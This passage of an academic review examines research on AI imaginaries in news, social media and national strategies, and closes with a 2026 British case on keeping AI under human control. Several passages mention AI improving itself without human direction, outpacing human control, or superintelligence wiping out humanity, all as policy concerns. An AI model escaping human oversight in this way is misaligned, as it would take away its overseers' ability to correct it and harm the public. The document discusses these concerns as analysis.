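Richter, Daria Dergacheva, Vasilisa Kuznetsova and Katzenbach used Twitter data to study how the participants in the debate changed over time, which interviews from two years could not show. According to conference notes on snurb.info, they collected German and English tweets through hashtags, mapped who retweeted whom, and classified the top 100 accounts in each language for every year from 2012 to 2021. ZeMKI's *New publication about stakeholders in the US and German AI discourse* (2026) reports that organised stakeholders became established in the German debate, while the types of stakeholder in the American data changed considerably. Katzenbach and Richter had earlier reported that industry dominated on Twitter as well.

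The comparison is less even than it looks because people all over the world tweet in English. Katzenbach and Richter described the contrast as one between "localised" and "international" debates. A small national debate may settle down sooner simply because fewer people join it. The team also tried to collect comparable data from the Chinese platform Weibo but gave up because it differed too much from Twitter.

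The choice of platform can affect which visions researchers find. In their contribution to the 2024 panel, Natalia Stanusch and Richard Rogers studied posts about the firing and return of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. On X (formerly Twitter), they found a group of posts calling for urgent government regulation. They found no such group on LinkedIn, where posts tended to portray governments as incompetent and the industry as able to solve the problem itself.

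The companies that own platforms are also participants. Richter calls them "multifaceted stakeholders" and uses Meta as her case. In her account, Meta is at once a business, a research institution, a media organisation and a body that governs what others may say. A researcher who classifies it only as "industry" misses most of these roles. Meta can change the design of its services, flag posts or suspend accounts, and it has an interest in how people imagine AI. This gives it a conflict of interest, but showing that it has used these powers to favour its own vision of AI would take separate evidence about particular decisions.

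In China, Zeng, Chung-hong Chan and Schäfer found WeChat articles as optimistic about AI as the *People's Daily* website, perhaps partly because of who writes on WeChat. In the study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, elites on WeChat stressed the government's role in regulating AI, while the general public on Zhihu put more weight on people's own responsibility. If such elites wrote most of the WeChat articles that Zeng and her co-authors collected, the articles' agreement with the party newspaper is less surprising and provides little evidence of how other Chinese citizens imagined AI.

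### Are these imaginaries or only frames?

A sceptic could accept all these findings and still deny that the team found any imaginaries. For the Chinese vision of AI expanding healthcare, the researchers established that newspapers described this future, called it desirable and quoted officials and technology companies in support. These findings concern communication, and the older concept of a frame would cover them. To count as an imaginary on Jasanoff's definition, the vision would also have to shape institutions, for example hospital budgets.

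Katzenbach made the same distinction in *Future imaginaries in the making and governing of digital technology* (2021), written with Astrid Mager. They argued that imaginaries, unlike "ephemeral visions and partisan ideas", are collectively held and institutionally stabilised. A topic model cannot show whether a vision meets those conditions.

The team replies, in Richter's dissertation, that the framework "does not seek to replace" Jasanoff's concept. It is meant to help researchers study the communicative part of an imaginary systematically, and it leaves room for other work on laws and budgets. This division of labour is sensible, since imaginaries do have to be performed in public, and ten years of similar coverage in 15 newspapers is decent evidence that a vision lasted.

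The reply works only if somebody does the other half of the work and the team limits its claims to the first half until then. The healthcare paper exceeds that limit by calling its visions "well-established" imaginaries on the evidence of newspapers alone. The team could have checked whether Chinese health authorities were buying the systems that the newspapers praised. Without such a check, "candidate imaginaries" would be a fairer name.

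The interviews come closer to meeting the objection. One Chinese interviewee recalled being told, after studying in Britain, that he might as well stay abroad if his business had nothing to do with AI, because Chinese policy supported only AI and semiconductors. American interviewees described the term "AI" as a way to attract funding. These are individual recollections, but they connect a vision to money, which newspaper articles about better hospitals do not. Other researchers face the same difficulty. Hendriks and colleagues, in their review of the wider literature, ask for more work on how imaginaries relate to neighbouring concepts and on the media that carry them.

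### Coverage after 2021

The healthcare articles and the tweets both end in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, but the team has since extended its news data. ZeMKI's *New Publication about the Discursive Order of AI* (2026) describes a study by Zeng, Daniela Mahl, Schäfer, Brause and Katzenbach of 18,746 articles from the three countries, published between 2012 and 2024. They found distinct national profiles alongside overlapping trends, similar to the pattern in the healthcare study. They built this study around a new concept, the "global discursive order", meaning how countries construct and contest talk about AI across borders. The term implies nothing about institutions, so the objection about frames applies less strongly to it.

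The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study from outside the team that covers the arrival of generative AI in the news. Researchers there and in Groningen examined *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They found plenty of fascination with systems such as ChatGPT, but also more nuanced and critical reporting than earlier accounts of media hype had suggested. The hopeful visions in the healthcare study may therefore be a poor guide to coverage of AI in general, even in the same countries. ChatGPT can't be the whole reason for the more critical tone, because Vicsek and colleagues found caution in American newspapers in the year before its release.

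## Do such visions shape AI governance, and how have other scholars received the idea?

Richter and colleagues argue that imaginaries "guide future expectations as well as mobilize resources", but they say little about how a picture of the future leads to a budget or a law. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) give the fullest account in *Talking AI into Being*, their study of national AI strategies. Together, the two works suggest roughly four steps from vision to policy.

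First, somebody promotes a vision in public, such as a minister who says that AI will shorten hospital waiting lists. If it catches on, officials, journalists and companies start to take it for granted. Then it comes to seem necessary. Bareis and Katzenbach take this step from Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who described how an option can become a promise, and then a requirement that engineers must meet and others must support. By then, a minister who refuses to pay for hospital AI has to explain why patients should go on waiting. Finally, the government funds the vision, writes a strategy around it and passes laws.

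Such commitments can be hard to undo, which Bareis and Katzenbach call lock-in. An institute that has used the money to hire staff will want the funding to continue, and politicians who promised great things risk their reputations if they don't deliver. This can happen even if the vision is inaccurate. Bareis and Katzenbach cite the communication scholar Vincent Mosco's remark that myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead".

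They also warn that the process is "anything but a linear progression from tech talk to technological reality", since sceptics, patent disputes or the fall of a government can interrupt it. Hendriks and colleagues describe a Swedish case in which technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air had strong backing from technical experts and some policymakers, but the vision behind them lacked wider support in society. If the path allows for exceptions like this, it is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a law, and it becomes hard to prove wrong.

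### What four governments wrote about AI

Bareis and Katzenbach analysed 14 documents, five from the United States and three each from China, France and Germany. The documents, all but one from 2017 to 2020, include the Pentagon's AI strategy, a Chinese development plan and a speech by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The researchers first grouped recurring themes without regard to country, then worked out how the themes combined into a story.

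The governments told much the same story. They described AI as a revolution already under way, either without precedent or as the latest in a line of national triumphs. One White House official described it as following American achievements in oil and medicine. They argued that international competition made AI necessary as well as inevitable. Germany warned in its high-tech strategy that "the fast beat the slow", and the Pentagon warned that failing to adopt AI would weaken alliances and lower living standards. They also said their countries needed leadership because AI could still turn out well or badly. Bareis and Katzenbach point out a tension between calling AI inevitable and calling for leadership, since it is hard to see what leaders have left to decide if nobody can stop AI.

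The governments promised very different societies. The German government wanted AI in manufacturing and tied it to participation and self-determination. The French government stressed medicine and clean transport, and Macron warned that technology could turn from an instrument of freedom into one of control. The Trump administration promised to empower American workers by removing barriers to business. The Chinese government wanted systems that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" and so help maintain social stability.

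This is good evidence that governments can attach the same arguments to different visions of society, but much weaker evidence of what those visions caused. A published strategy belongs to the last step of the path, so the documents cannot establish who promoted the vision earlier or why the government adopted it. Bareis and Katzenbach also chose a method that "does not primarily focus on content", meaning announcements of policy, funding or regulation. Their claim that government money helps bring about the imagined futures is plausible, but they did not trace how it was spent.

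Bareis and Katzenbach end with a warning about technological fixes. The Chinese plan, for example, presents AI as an opportunity for a country with an ageing population and environmental problems. People who expect AI to solve such problems may argue less about pensions or pollution. Debates about AI itself can narrow in the same way. Bareis and Katzenbach quote Julia Powles, who complained that people always try to fix AI systems and never consider "a different system or no system at all". The danger is real, but they studied promises in government documents and did not measure whether public debate narrowed. The German parliament's 2018 commission of inquiry suggests that at least some debate survived there.

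### The growing role of companies

Bareis and Katzenbach consider the state crucial because it can back its visions with money and rules. In *Future imaginaries in the making and governing of digital technology*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, Mager and Katzenbach put more weight on companies. They call imaginaries "multiple, contested, and commodified", whereas earlier work often described a single vision that the state carries out. They conclude that technology companies increasingly dominate these imaginaries and, through their rhetoric, technologies and business models, partly absorb the ability of public institutions to govern the future.

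A company's vision can take effect without a law. If a search company decides to answer questions with AI-written text, millions of people may receive those answers before any parliament debates the change.

The national strategies limit this argument. Many of the same American companies operate in the United States, France and Germany, yet the three governments promised different things, which would be surprising if companies dictated the visions. It seems more likely that companies have persuaded governments that AI is coming and matters enormously, while governments still decide how to describe its purpose.

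### An illustration from Britain

The following case illustrates the path and does not come from Schäfer's team or from Bareis and Katzenbach. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He asked for international agreement on four "guardrails":

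- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. His vision resembles the German and American counter-imaginary of AI as a tool. But supporters of that counter-imaginary dismissed talk of a takeover, while Burnham thinks people could lose control unless governments act.

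He has promoted the vision in public. In September he told the United Nations that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

The principles have had a mixed reception. Liam Byrne, an MP who questioned him in November, said they echoed a report that he and other MPs had published a fortnight earlier. But Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers wanted to go further and ban superintelligence, but the government rejected the idea. President Trump told the same UN meeting, hours before Burnham spoke, that he would resist attempts to restrain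 what he called "super intelligence". A compact without the United States would have little power over many of the leading developers.

Burnham expresses the sense of necessity very strongly, speaking of a "dangerous tipping point" and saying nations must act urgently. This fits Bareis and Katzenbach's observation that a frightening picture of the future casts leaders as rescuers. There is less evidence that other governments feel the same urgency.

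The last step is only partly complete. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had added £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, though it is unclear how much of this will help keep humans in control. The AI Security Institute, a government body, is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting. There is no dedicated AI law, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement first. The cyber security bill that Burnham promised to pass concerns attacks on essential services, a different problem. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and demanded immediate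 action.

The order of events also departs from the path. The AI Security Institute dates from Rishi Sunak's time as prime minister, and Burnham read the committee the letter in which the institute warned that AI could outpace human control. So an existing institution helped produce the vision that now justifies giving it more to do.

There are other explanations for Burnham's policy. In the transcript that Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister said that more AI-assisted cyber-attacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined, and that people at the leading AI companies had told him intervention was needed. Their influence fits Mager and Katzenbach's argument about corporate power, but their call for intervention is hard to reconcile with the 2023 chapter's account of companies lobbying for deregulation.

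### Could interests explain both the vision and the policy?

A critic could accept that visions and policies go together but argue that something else causes both. Germany has a large manufacturing industry, so its government had reason to imagine AI in factories and to fund it there, whatever anyone said about the future. A rich country with capable ministries can publish a grand strategy and carry it out, while a poor one may manage neither. Bareis and Katzenbach almost invite this objection when they write that imaginaries "reflect" the cultural, political and economic differences between countries, because imaginaries that only reflected those differences would not explain policy.

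The best reply is that interests alone don't determine which policy to choose. German manufacturers want profits, but a ministry can't tell from this whether to fund robots or chips, or whether strict rules will help or hurt exports. Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng's German and American interviewees disagreed about that effect of regulation. People need some idea of what AI will become before they can judge which policy serves their interests. On this view, visions work together with interests, and the argument doesn't require that visions come first.

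That reply shows that visions could matter. To find out whether they do, researchers need cases where other causes stay the same, which comparisons between countries seldom provide. Hendriks and colleagues discuss research by Sebastian Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff on how three countries adopted the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's innovation model. Britain concentrated it at Cambridge, Portugal built a nationwide network to catch up with other countries, and Singapore used it to form global alliances that would make up for its small size. These visions differ, but Singapore's size could explain its choice even without a vision.

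Changes within a single country are more promising evidence. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, contrast two American executive orders. President Biden's 2023 order triggered regulation when the computation used to train an AI model exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump's 2025 order treated regulation as a possible obstacle to American leadership. National wealth and government capacity changed little between the two orders, so they cannot explain the reversal. Interests still might explain it, because the two presidents answered to different voters and donors.

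Evidence from lawmaking would help more. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite Onur Bakiner's study of 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act. Bakiner found several competing imaginaries, and stakeholders disagreed with lawmakers about how the nature of AI should affect regulation. Lawmakers therefore received rival visions and did not simply share those of the respondents. The next step would be to find out which responses changed the text of the law, and whether officials ever followed a vision against their own apparent interests.

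### When does a vision become "communal"?

In *The voyages of concepts*, Mark Carrigan, who writes about AI in higher education, raises a different problem. He finds it plausible that shared imagination plays a part in social life, and he credits the concept with drawing attention to competing visions. But he doubts that researchers can single out one vision and call it an imaginary. Jasanoff uses that term for a vision that a group has "communally adopted". Carrigan asks how this differs from many individuals coming round to the same idea because they influence one another. If it doesn't differ, then "we call it communal because it has spread", and calling the idea of an AI race a communal vision doesn't explain why it caught on in Washington.

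In the 2023 chapter, Richter and colleagues quote Mager and Katzenbach's view that the concept combines "resonance among collectives, the allocation of resources, and the adoption into practices". A researcher can examine budgets and working routines separately from how many people share a vision, so "imaginary" can mean more than "popular idea".

This answer creates a new problem for the causal claim, because if funding is part of what makes a vision an imaginary, then imaginaries attract funding by definition. Researchers can avoid this by first measuring support for a vision and later checking whether funding followed. The project team's 2025 definition allows such a test.

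Carrigan also objects that imaginaries seem to lose their internal conflicts once they count as communal, although even the factions of a political party disagree about its future. Richter largely answers this objection by treating imaginaries as ongoing negotiations. Carrigan suspects that the "communal" requirement will disappear as the concept moves into new fields. The 2025 definition did drop it, which at least makes the circularity less of a problem for the team.

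### Reception

The review by Hendriks and colleagues describes the field that the 2023 chapter joined, though it includes only articles published up to 2021 and so does not cover the chapter itself. They began with 1,823 publications that cited Jasanoff and Kim's main works and kept 306 articles, leaving out those that mentioned the concept only in passing. These articles appeared in 150 journals, 105 of which published only one. Energy was the most common topic, while AI belonged to a group of studies on data and digital technology. Fewer than ten articles dealt with historical imaginaries.

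Hendriks and colleagues conclude that researchers have developed the concept in four directions, examining how visions become imaginaries, how imaginaries change over time, how they compare across groups and scales, and how places and physical things affect them. They describe the move from vision to imaginary as "neither automatic nor linear". They are less satisfied with research on power. They argue that scholars have found many imaginaries based on trust in technology to solve social problems, but need to explain better why these last and how they affect policy.

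One study in the review supports the findings of Brause and her co-authors on healthcare. Larry Au found that China's precision medicine policy stressed demographic change and competition with the United States, whereas the American approach stressed patient empowerment. Brause's team found a similar contrast in newspapers, so its result is unlikely to be just a quirk of press coverage.

Oldenburg and Papyshev cite the 2023 chapter only in passing, as an example of research on AI imaginaries. They compare three groups that disagree about AI's risks, using one text for each.

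| Group | Text | Imagined future | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk proponents | *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Superintelligent AI wipes out humanity unless governments halt or strictly control its development | Governments, through global coordination |
| Accelerationists | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen | Technology brings growth and abundance | Entrepreneurs and markets |
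| Critical AI scholars | The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute | Technology serves marginalised communities, which can also refuse it | Communities and grassroots movements |

They compared the future each text describes, the social order it favours, the role it gives science and how much it leaves to human choice. Their main conclusion is that all three are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its preferred solution. This is too broad a use of "deterministic". A warning that AI will deepen inequality unless communities resist it makes sense only if resistance can work, and a call to halt superintelligence only if governments can halt it. The term fits Andreessen's faith in markets better.

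Oldenburg and Papyshev also call imaginaries "rhetorical frames", which removes the distinction that Richter and colleagues had worked to establish. They write that imaginaries shape governance, but concede that it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. Their evidence for now is a resemblance between manifestos and policies. They find one in Britain, for example, where the AI Security Institute researches both catastrophic risks and present harms such as bias.

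Their remedy is a "pragmatic" approach, in which governments test policies on a small scale and revise them according to the results. They acknowledge that nobody can learn this way from a catastrophe that leaves no second chance. They compare AI with nuclear power, where regulators learned from accidents, but leave open whether the comparison holds.

Other scholars have cited the chapter for the general point that stories about AI can help bring about what they describe. No direct criticism of it has turned up, though some may exist. Richter and colleagues themselves give the bluntest assessment of its approach, writing in the chapter that the concept "remains underdeveloped" both in theory and as a tool for empirical research.
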